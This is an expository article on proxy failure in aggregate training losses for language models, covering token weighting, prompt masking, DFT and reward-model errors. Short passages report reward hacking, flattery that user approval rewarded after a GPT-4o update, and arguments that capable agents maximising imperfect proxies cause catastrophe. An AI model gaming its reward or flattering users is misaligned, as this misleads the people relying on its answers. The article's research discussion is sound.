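# Proxy failure when training on aggregate loss functions

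## What an aggregate loss is and how it can mislead

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a single score, the loss. This score is nearly always an aggregate loss, which is a sum or average of many smaller losses or rewards, one for each token, response or example. When the parts are rewards, training raises the total, which is equivalent to lowering its negative. The aggregate is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want, such as correct answers or sound advice. Sometimes the proxy improves while what they want gets worse or stops improving, which is called proxy failure.

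Models are usually trained by gradient descent. At each step, a computer calculates the rate at which the loss would change as each parameter increases. The list of these rates is the gradient. The computer then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. For predicting text, the loss on one token is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.9 gives 0.105, and 0.1 gives 2.303.

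Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text in this way, then fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, usually with the same cross-entropy loss averaged over their tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or another AI system judge which of several responses is better, and developers train a reward model to score responses in a way that predicts those judgements. The language model then generates responses, and training raises the probability of those that score highly. Developers often add a KL penalty, a loss term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the same model before RLHF. The penalty limits how far training can change the model to raise its score.

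Later sections refer to two variants, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others. A response's advantage is how much better or worse it did than its group. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

All these methods combine their parts in roughly the same way:

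L = w₁l₁ + w₂l₂ + … + wₙlₙ

Each l is a smaller loss, and its weight w sets how much it counts. A plain average sets every weight to 1/n. This is still a choice of weights, and it treats a unit of loss as equally important wherever it occurs. Objective weighting means changing the weights. A targeted loss computes a term only on the tokens, inputs or behaviours that matter for a stated purpose.

### One token in a hundred

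Suppose a model must write a 100-token response. Ninety-nine tokens are formatting, such as headings, brackets and stock phrases. The other is a "yes" or "no" that tells a patient whether two drugs are safe together. Here are two models that training might produce.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each formatting token | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the right decision token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
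| Loss on the decision token | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Sum over 100 tokens | 10.005 | 7.253 |
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.073 |

Model B has the lower mean loss, so a developer who went by the loss would choose it. But B gives the patient the wrong answer nine times in ten, or every time if the program always takes the more probable of the two words. B is only slightly better on each formatting token, giving the correct one a probability of about 95% where A gives about 90%. Over 99 formatting tokens, these small gains lower B's total loss by 4.95 relative to A's, while its much worse prediction on the decision token raises it by only 2.20.

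The arithmetic is correct. The sum of the token losses is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole response, and B gives the reference response a probability about 16 times higher than A does. B therefore predicts the text better than A, even though it gives worse advice about drugs.

Fresh test data might not expose the problem either. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model really has improved on the measure, but the measure was never quite right. B could have the lower mean loss on every new batch of medical text and still be wrong about the drugs.

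Now let the decision token count w times as much as a formatting token. A's total becomes 9.9 + 0.105w and B's becomes 4.95 + 2.303w. A has the lower total once w exceeds 4.95 ÷ 2.197, or about 2.25, which raises the decision token's share of the weight from 1% to about 2.2%. This correction is modest, but it requires knowing which token decides the answer, a difficulty that token-weighting methods for SFT try to overcome. The threshold also rises with length, and would be about 22.5 with 990 formatting tokens instead of 99.

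### When the weights matter

The comparison between A and B leaves out a possible third model, with B's loss on the formatting and A's loss on the decision. This model would have a lower aggregate loss than either A or B under any positive weights.

To prove the general rule, suppose that one setting of the parameters gives every part its lowest possible loss. Any other setting has at least as high a loss on each part, so its weighted sum is at least as high for any positive weights. The sums are equal only if the losses are equal on every part. Reweighting therefore doesn't change the optimum, and a developer who could reach it would have no reason to worry about the weights.

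Weights matter when the parts of the loss compete. They may compete for capacity, when the model has too few parameters to fit them all well. They may also compete for training time, because the gradient of L is the weighted sum of the gradients of its parts. A part with a small weight contributes little to each step, so a run that stops early can leave it barely learned even though a longer run would have learned it.

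The parts may also have their lowest losses at different parameter values. In a model with a single parameter θ, for example, 99 parts might have loss θ² and one part loss (θ − 1)². The plain average is lowest at θ = 0.01, where the one part's loss is still about 0.98. Giving that part a weight of 99 moves the minimum to 0.5. The outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse make up the Pareto front, which here consists of the outcomes for θ from 0 to 1. Changing the weights moves the model along the front but doesn't move the front itself. The same is true of worst-group training, which lowers the largest of several group losses instead of their average.

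### Qualities that no term measures

Reweighting assumes that some term in the loss measures the quality we want. Suppose the reference response in the drug example is wrong. Cross-entropy on the decision token measures agreement with the reference, so a larger weight makes the model learn the mistake faster. None of the 100 terms measures whether the response is true, and reweighting them can't change that. Reweighting might still improve an unmeasured quality if it happens to correlate with something the loss does measure, but nothing in the loss would keep it improving.

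The philosopher Neth (2026) draws the same distinction in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If the true value of an outcome is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β, then x + y is a proxy with the right variables but the wrong weights. A "subset proxy" leaves out a variable. Neth also mentions proxies that measure something else that correlates with the true value. User approval is this kind of proxy for good advice, and it can reward flattery, as GPT-4o users found after an update in April 2025.

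*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposed the term "proxy failure" as a common name for something that economists, educators, ecologists and AI researchers had each described separately. Its opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. People handed in thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, people released the now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

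John and colleagues modelled the phrase "proxy failure" on "market failure", and use it to mean that a proxy diverges from the goal, not that it becomes useless. On their account, optimising an imperfect proxy creates a pressure towards divergence, and the proxy diverges if nothing in the system counterbalances that pressure. The rat breeders gamed their proxy deliberately, but gradient descent produces the same pattern without anyone intending it.

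The best-known older name for this is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the statistical point more carefully: even if a proxy and a goal are positively correlated in one set of circumstances, whatever maximises the proxy will not necessarily maximise the goal.

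In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on the paper by John and colleagues, Pernu (2024) argued that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view of the system one takes. This argument has some merit, since Model B is a success to anyone who wants to predict text. But developers who fine-tune a model generally have a purpose in mind, and they can judge the proxy against that.

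### How bad is it to leave something out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the omission problem mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI agent an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Suppose each attribute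 starts at 4 and cannot fall below zero, which gives a true value of 16. If the system first raises revenue and engagement quality until it reaches the limit, at about 5.8 each, true value rises to 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. The system can then increase its objective further only by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a true value of 14.1.

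Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is general. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could trade a little more of that attribute for something the objective includes. They also prove the stronger result that, under a technical condition on values and resources, optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

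Neth points out that the proviso matters a great deal. Suppose that true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit means that maximising x ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. True value then falls from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises slightly, from 4, if they both start at 2. Neth also objects that the technical condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can fail on such scales too.

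Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which that feature sits at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leads to a world worse than the present one. The condition seems easy to satisfy in fine-tuning, since a pretrained model is truthful at least some of the time, and a model that was never truthful would presumably be worse however polite it became. But the result concerns optimisation that continues until the proxy is maximised, and a fine-tuning run may stop well before that.

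People use proxies because they often work. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, tries to build a model in which optimising for almost the right thing is worse than not optimising at all, and finds this surprisingly difficult. If the proxy is the goal plus some unrelated noise, optimising the proxy harder still improves the goal on average under a wide range of assumptions. *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that maximising a proxy does less for the goal than maximising the goal would, which is trivially true. The second is that maximising the proxy will eventually make the goal start to fall, which need not hold for an arbitrary pair of proxy and goal.

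Formal work since then has looked for the dividing line. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that it depends on the tail of the proxy's distribution, meaning how often the proxy takes extreme values, and calls for measurements of such tails in real applications. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) ties the outcome to the agent's capability. Given any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy improves on the present state if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want.

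None of this contradicts Neth, who accepts that optimising a proxy can improve things in the short run. The disagreement is over whether anyone can tell when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Neth considers the more relaxed policy of stopping when things get worse, and points out that it requires someone to notice the decline.

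In language-model training, a second measure can sometimes reveal when gains on the first are misleading. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the reward models to train the language model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. However, both reward models learned from the same kind of human judgement, so they would share any blind spots in it.

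### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy that departs further from the goal can be the better one to train on. It analyzes what happens in policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO, when the proxy gives some responses the wrong reward. A model gives each response an internal score, called a logit, and converts it into a probability. In the simplest version of the paper's setting, the logit grows at a rate equal to the response's current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward.

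Some reward errors have little or no effect on training. If a response wrongly receives a reward below the model's starting average, it will generally not gain probability, and the error does no damage unless that response was the best one available. An error on a response that the starting model almost never produces also has little effect, because the response's tiny probability scales down the effect of the error. But as training gets longer, the starting probability must be exponentially smaller to guarantee this. The failure described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore remains possible. In that failure, strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered, and superficial features dominate the score.

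Other errors in the proxy help training. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a true reward of 1, a mediocre response 0.8 and all others −1. If the starting model produces the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, the average reward is −0.44, and the mediocre response's logit grows about 26 times as fast as the best one's. Probability concentrates on the mediocre response, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and training stalls. A proxy that mistakenly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this stall, which can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

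Ranking a bad response above the best one is an obvious error in a reward function, but giving a bad response a middling reward can also do harm through the same mechanism. If the model already tends to produce that response, the middling reward can stall training for a long time. So the same reward function can be a good proxy for one starting model and a poor one for another.

The proofs cover a much simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models, and tested whether accuracy measures that don't count the harmless errors better predicted which reward model gave the best results. They usually did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so these measures are a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

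Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on prompts with two constraints each, such as that the response must start with a verb. One version of the reward averaged the two constraints, giving 0.5 for each one satisfied. The other gave 1 for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. A response that satisfies both scores highest on each constraint, so changing the weights cannot change the optimum, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. When the starting model met one constraint noticeably more often than the other, the averaged reward could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the starting model met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. With some very unequal pairs, however, the averaged reward taught both constraints quickly, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

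## Averaging over tokens in supervised fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a model on example responses tend to judge the run by the mean cross-entropy per token on held-out examples, the same measure they train on. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) tested how well this mean tracks what a model can do. They invented 120 facts about fictional entities, such as the capital of a made-up country, and wrote each fact as 30 differently phrased question-answer pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 20 phrasings of each fact for 12 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the other ten.

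The mean loss and the failure rate both fell for the first few epochs. Between epochs 5 and 12, the mean loss on the test answers rose 60%, to 0.346, while the failure rate rose only about 3 points, from 12.4% to 15.2%. The median loss per token fell to about 0.0001 and stayed near zero. Over all 12 epochs, the failure rate had a correlation of 0.27 with the mean loss and 0.84 with the median. These figures are for answers generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. For answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.91.

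### How a few tokens move the mean

Cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, although a model that always picks the most probable token is almost certainly wrong in both cases. Suppose 95 of 100 tokens have a loss near zero and the other five have a probability of 0.01. The mean loss is 0.23. If those five probabilities fall to 0.0001, the mean doubles to 0.46, but the median loss and the number of mistakes stay the same.

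Something similar happened to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Late in training, its loss rose 47% at the 95th percentile and 77% at the 99th. The worst test items were mostly sentences with a blank to fill, such as "Above Nimbusglade floats ____", where the answer was "Skyhold" and the model put a question mark instead. The model had not forgotten these facts, since it answered correctly when the questions were phrased in other ways. The mean loss rose steeply while the answers got only slightly worse, unlike in the 100-token drug example, where the mean fell while the decision that mattered got worse.

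But the median is not a generally better proxy. Choosing the epoch with the lowest mean loss would have selected epoch 4, which had the best accuracy (87.7%), while choosing the lowest median would have selected epoch 12 (84.8%). By epoch 12, the median was so close to zero that further decreases carried no information about accuracy. The median's high correlation seems to arise largely because both curves drop steeply and then level off.

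Guo and colleagues found a sharper conflict in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities. They trained a teacher with 34 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and then trained several students of the same size. One student learned from all of the teacher's probabilities. The others learned only from the probabilities of the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position, rescaled to add up to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 200 story continuations from each model from 1 to 5.

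| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile loss | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student had the worst mean loss but the best score. It had no training signal to give probability to tokens outside the teacher's top five, so its loss was very high whenever the real story used one. About 2.9% of tokens had a loss above 10 under this student, compared with 0.4% under the teacher. That difference alone adds about 0.25 to the student's mean loss, nearly the whole gap between the two models.

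The top-5 student's lead over the student that learned from all tokens is statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher is not, and all the scores are low. The models wrote their stories by sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which hides poor predictions of rare words. Guo and colleagues accept that the mean is still the right measure for anyone who needs rare words or accurate probabilities.

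The mean loss also tracked the judge's score very well for models trained from scratch. Across 18 saved versions of such models, which differed in size, learning rate or length of training, its rank correlation with the judge's score was −0.977 (negative because a lower loss is better), against −0.186 among the teacher and its students. The mean and the median agreed on which of two models was better in 96% of pairs in the first group and 51% in the second. In the Qwen run, they agreed on only 18% of pairs of epochs. So the mean seems reliable when training improves most tokens together, but not when it improves some and worsens others. Disagreement between the mean and the median is an easily computed warning sign of the second case, at least in models this small.

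### Do easy tokens crowd out the important ones?

The opposite complaint is that a few important tokens count for too little. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that syntax and stock phrases vastly outnumber the words that are crucial to a piece of reasoning. They say the easy tokens dominate training before the model can learn the rare ones, a problem they call gradient starvation. They propose weighting each token's loss by its "priority". This is objective weighting, except that a priority can also be negative, which trains the model to make the token less likely.

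This position paper relies on other people's experiments, which support some of its claims better than others. LIMA, a 2023 project, got strong results from about 1,000 examples, which is good evidence that a small, well-chosen dataset can rival a large one. Several groups have also improved benchmark scores by dropping or down-weighting tokens, which shows that some selections help but doesn't explain why. On gradient starvation, Shen and colleagues state that the average gradient from an easy token is much larger than the average gradient from a hard one. They cite earlier work for this but do not measure it.

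As written, the inequality is hard to reconcile with cross-entropy. If the correct token has probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit has size 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.95 gives a gradient of size 0.05, and a token with a probability of 0.1 gives 0.9, 18 times as large. This suggests that hard tokens usually have larger gradients, but it doesn't refute the inequality, because the effect on the model's parameters also depends on the rest of the network.

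The complaint is more plausible as a claim about total gradient size. In the drug example, the gradient sizes of 99 formatting tokens, each predicted with probability 0.95, sum to 4.95, against 0.9 for the decision token. But this total shrinks as the model learns, falling to about 0.1 once the formatting tokens reach 0.999. Easy tokens can therefore delay the learning of important ones, but a long enough run will usually correct this unless the two sets of tokens conflict.

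Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-GO*, come closest to measuring the problem. They sorted tokens with LLMLingua-2, a small model that predicts which words can safely be cut from a prompt. In ordinary fine-tuning, words that carry meaning, such as "neurons", had an average loss of 0.72, and function words, such as "is" and "and", had 0.59. The two averages started close together and moved apart during training. Starvation would produce this gap, but the gap would also appear if content words were simply harder to predict, however long the training.

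### Leaving out the prompt

The most widely used remedy is to give the prompt a weight of zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states the usual reason: the 2026 guide warns that loss on the user's question wastes gradient signal and can make a model memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. In 2025, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, put this practice into a more general formula:

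L = −(λₚ Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ Σ log p(response tokens)) / N

N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Masking the prompt means setting λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1. The researchers trained 525 models, one for each combination of five base models, three datasets and 35 pairs of weights, and averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks. Masking was not the best setting for any of the 15 combinations of base model and dataset, and the best weights scored an average of 6.55% higher in relative terms.

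This is weaker evidence against masking than it sounds, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they report. If the weights made no difference and the winner were random, masking would still have about a 65% chance of winning none of the 15 comparisons.

Counting each benchmark separately gives 75 cases. The best λₚ was 0 in 32 of them, but the best λᵣ was 1 in only 18. So in at least 14 cases the winning loss was the ordinary masked loss multiplied by a constant other than 1. That loss gives tokens the same relative weights as masking does, so a better balance between prompt and response can't explain the improvement in those cases.

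Luck is unlikely to explain all 15 gains, since six were above 10%. The largest raised Mistral-7B's score from 53.24 to 64.02. Two earlier studies that Chatterjee and colleagues summarise suggest that loss on the prompt helps mainly when the responses are short or the training examples are few. The best weights also depend on the purpose. The average best λₚ was 0.48 for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and 0.17 for BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

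### Choosing tokens within the response

It is much harder to tell which words of a response matter than to tell the response from the prompt. One early approach, Rho-1, used a second model to decide. It was designed for continued pretraining, and others later adapted it to fine-tuning. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, first trained a small model, TinyLlama, on mathematical web pages in the ordinary way and tracked the loss on individual tokens. The loss clearly fell on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low throughout on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

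A high loss doesn't show that a token is worth learning, since it may be a random number or a typing error. Rho-1 therefore trains a reference model on high-quality text and computes an excess loss for each token:

excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

A random number has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is small. A token has a large excess loss when the current model predicts it badly and the reference model predicts it well, which suggests that it is learnable. The method keeps the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss for TinyLlama, or the top 70% for Mistral-7B, and gives the rest a weight of zero.

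With Rho-1 instead of ordinary training, TinyLlama's average score on a set of mathematical and scientific tests rose from 21.6% to 38.1%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 55.8% to 66.2%. But the reference model was trained on half a billion tokens of curated and AI-written mathematics that the ordinary runs did not use, and using it to select tokens passes on some of that information. When Lin and colleagues tried the method without high-quality reference data, the average improvement was at most 3.3%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra data.

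Kim and colleagues avoid the need to decide in advance how much the important tokens should count. Their method, SFT-GO, splits the tokens into two groups and adds the larger of the two group losses:

L = (1 − λ) L(all tokens) + λ max(L(important), L(other))

This is a form of worst-group training, applied to tokens instead of examples. With λ at 0.9 and LLMLingua-2 used to score token importance, the average benchmark score of Llama-3.1-8B after training on LIMA rose from 45.12 to 47.33. Scores in three other settings rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the gains mostly exceed the variation between runs.

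It's less clear that the gains came from emphasis on important tokens. Kim and colleagues also sorted tokens by TF-IDF, a statistic that is high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. With this sorting, the important group's loss quickly fell below the other group's, so the "worst group" was the unimportant one for most of the run. Yet this version scored 46.95 on the same test, nearly as high as the version with LLMLingua-2.

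The average also hides some drops in score. With LLMLingua-2, Llama-3.1-8B gained about 7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But it lost 0.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when the prompt included five worked examples.

TF-IDF can also set each token's weight directly. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2026) uses it this way to stop models from memorising text. The researchers hid 100 passages in the training data, each repeated ten times, and measured the longest stretch that a model could reproduce. The weighting shortened this stretch by 14% on average across five models trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. When the researchers trained all the parameters of TinyLlama, the stretch fell from 8.3 tokens to 3.5. Summaries and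 answers to questions stayed about as good as before. These results are good evidence that token weights can change what a model memorises, but not that they improve its answers.

### Scaling each token by the model's own probability

The methods so far mostly try to give difficult or informative tokens more influence, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) gives them less. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives DFT by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, where the gradient is an average over the model's own responses, weighted by reward. The SFT gradient has the same form if only a response that exactly matches the reference earns a reward, equal to 1 divided by the model's probability of producing that reference. A reference that the model would produce one time in a million therefore earns a reward of a million.

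Wu and colleagues argue that these huge rewards make training unstable and push the model to overfit unusual wordings. Their remedy is to multiply by the probability again, which cancels the division. Doing this for whole responses is numerically unstable, so they apply it to each token:

L = −Σ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the correct token at position t, and sg stands for "stop gradient", which means the computer treats the factor as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The function −p log p is zero at p = 1 and approaches zero as p approaches zero, so without the stop gradient, training would further lower the probability of any correct token below about 0.37.

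The effect is clearest in the gradient on the correct token's logit, which has size 1 − p under the plain loss and p(1 − p) under DFT.

| Probability of the correct token | Plain loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

DFT shrinks the gradient a hundredfold for a token with probability 0.01. The plain loss gives this token 99 times as much influence as one with probability 0.99, while DFT gives them equal influence. The table also shows that the plain gradient on a logit never exceeds 1, so the reward of a million doesn't make the actual updates enormous. In the rewritten formula, that reward offsets the rarity of the response.

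Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 21.25% to 23.62% with plain SFT and to 37.15% with DFT. The other four models also had higher average scores with DFT than with plain SFT. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, plain SFT reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. This is a clear case of proxy failure, because training on worked solutions with the plain loss made the model worse at solving hard problems.

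### Why the remedies disagree

Before language models, a common way to reweight examples was focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, which reduces the influence of examples that a model already predicts well. DFT does the opposite, reducing the influence of examples that the model predicts badly. They can't both be right for the same tokens, and DFT looks like a poor choice in the drug example, where the decision token has a probability of 0.1 under Model B. That token's gradient is about 18 times that of a formatting token under the plain loss, but less than twice as large under DFT.

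A model may give a reference token a low probability because the token is new to the model, is a mistake, or is one of several equally good words. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, illustrate the last case with "essentially", since "basically" would often do as well. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, can help identify such cases, but it is also high around meaningless fillers such as "umm".

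The RankTuner method compares the rank of the correct token in the model's predictions with the rank it would have on average if the model's probabilities were accurate. If the model is nearly certain of another token and the correct one ranks fifth, the correct token's weight rises to about 1.5. If the model is so unsure that a rank of five is typical, the weight stays at 1.

Yu and colleagues inserted noise into training text to see which tokens each weighting method would emphasise. The tenth of tokens with the largest weights contained 55% of the noise with entropy-based weights, 40% with probability-based weights, and 26% with RankTuner. RankTuner did best, but a random tenth of the tokens would have contained only 10%.

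### Does the right loss depend on what the model knows?

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, offer a simple explanation for the disagreement. If a model already knows a subject well, its low-probability tokens are mostly noise and training should play them down. If it knows almost nothing, those tokens are what it has to learn. They study a family of losses with one adjustable number:

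f(p) = (1 − p^α) / α

The gradient on the correct logit has size p^α(1 − p). As α approaches 0, this approaches the gradient of the plain loss, and at α = 1 it equals the gradient of DFT. Larger values of α shift the emphasis further towards tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

They estimated a model's knowledge by the average probability it gave the correct tokens before fine-tuning, and compared the two losses in three domains. The third was a set of puzzles in which the model must read a word drawn in large letters made of smaller characters, a task they expected to be absent from pretraining.

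| Domain | Average probability before training | Model | Score with plain loss | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 0.8 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | about 0.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The other models tested in each domain fit the pattern. The losses ranked in the same order in mathematics and on the puzzles, and differed slightly in either direction in medicine. On the puzzles, training with the α = 1 loss was worse than no training. It lowered the similarity between the model's guesses and the right words from 44.9 to 10.2 on a 100-point scale, while the plain loss raised it to 82.5.

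The three domains differ in many ways besides the model's ability in each, such as the length and style of the answers. A better test holds the task fixed and changes the model, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* includes two such comparisons. In general instruction tuning, the plain loss performed better at 3 billion parameters and α = 1 performed better at 14 billion. In mathematics, the advantage of α = 1 grew as model size increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Both results support the explanation. The accompanying theorem adds less support because it covers only the first instant of training and represents a weak model as one that gives every token the same probability.

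In another experiment in the paper, Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 10% of tokens that it already predicted best. The model scored roughly 34%, higher than with any other selection, compared with 17% when it was trained with the plain loss on all tokens. This result is harder to interpret, because the model must have been nearly certain of those tokens already and so can't have learned much mathematics from them.

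Part of the gain probably comes from raising the probability of tokens the model already rated most likely. Wu and colleagues tested their models by sampling from the full range of token probabilities, and each unlikely token sampled in a long solution could introduce an error. A loss that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens would improve the score on such a test even if the model learned nothing new. Tests that always take the most probable token would help separate this effect from learning.

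Average probability is also an imperfect guide to knowledge, as *Beyond Log Likelihood* acknowledges, because a model can be confident and wrong. If developers fine-tune a model to correct a false belief, the model gives a low probability to the tokens that make up the correction, and DFT nearly ignores those tokens. DFT therefore seems a bad choice for correcting false beliefs, even in a subject the model mostly knows well.

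### The September 2026 re-examination

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared DFT with several related methods under the same conditions and noted that they all multiply the loss on the correct token by a weight that is zero or positive. Such a weight can make the model learn a token faster or slower, but its direct effect is only to raise that token's logit or leave it unchanged, so it can't reverse something harmful the model has learned.

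Their alternative, SCALE, first fine-tunes a model with LoRA and the plain loss and freezes the result. A second stage learns a multiplier λ for the change that fine-tuning made at each point in the network. A λ of 1 keeps the change, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 exaggerates it. This stage only minimises entropy and has no signal about which answers are correct. SCALE raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.47% with plain LoRA to 37.84%, compared with 32.81% for DFT. The SCALE figure is optimistic because the researchers tried 42 ranges for λ and reported the best result on the test itself. Even so, a large gain from minimising entropy alone supports the suspicion that more concentrated predictions account for much of the improvement in mathematics.

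EAFT, a rival method, reduces the weight of tokens where the model assigns most of its probability to a different token. If such conflicts were the main cause of the harm in mathematics, EAFT should have helped, but it scored within about a point of plain LoRA on all three models. DFT, which reduces the weight of every improbable token, scored far higher.

The comparison also covered programming, where the results look quite different.

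| Base model | Maths, plain | Maths, DFT | Code, before training | Code, plain | Code, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.47 | 32.81 | 26.38 | 30.19 | 32.81 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.93 | 37.52 | 38.50 | 43.22 | 42.22 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.00 | 34.66 | 39.70 | 45.72 | 40.04 |

DFT won easily in mathematics on all three models. But it had already passed this test, since all three papers on probability-based losses trained on NuminaMath and used the same five benchmarks. In programming, DFT helped the model that was weakest at the start, slightly hurt the next, and hurt the strongest most. This is the opposite of what *Beyond Log Likelihood* suggests, which also reports that α = 1 beat the plain loss in its own programming experiments.

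These results may not conflict with the theory, which concerns the probability that a model gives to the training text. A model can write good programs while giving low probability to text in the style of a particular dataset. Li, He and colleagues do not report those probabilities, and three models are too few to establish a trend. Still, a developer who chose DFT because Qwen3-4B-Base was already good at programming would have lost almost all the benefit of fine-tuning, since the plain loss improved the model's score by 6 points and DFT improved it by 0.3.

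## Averaging over responses of different lengths in reinforcement learning

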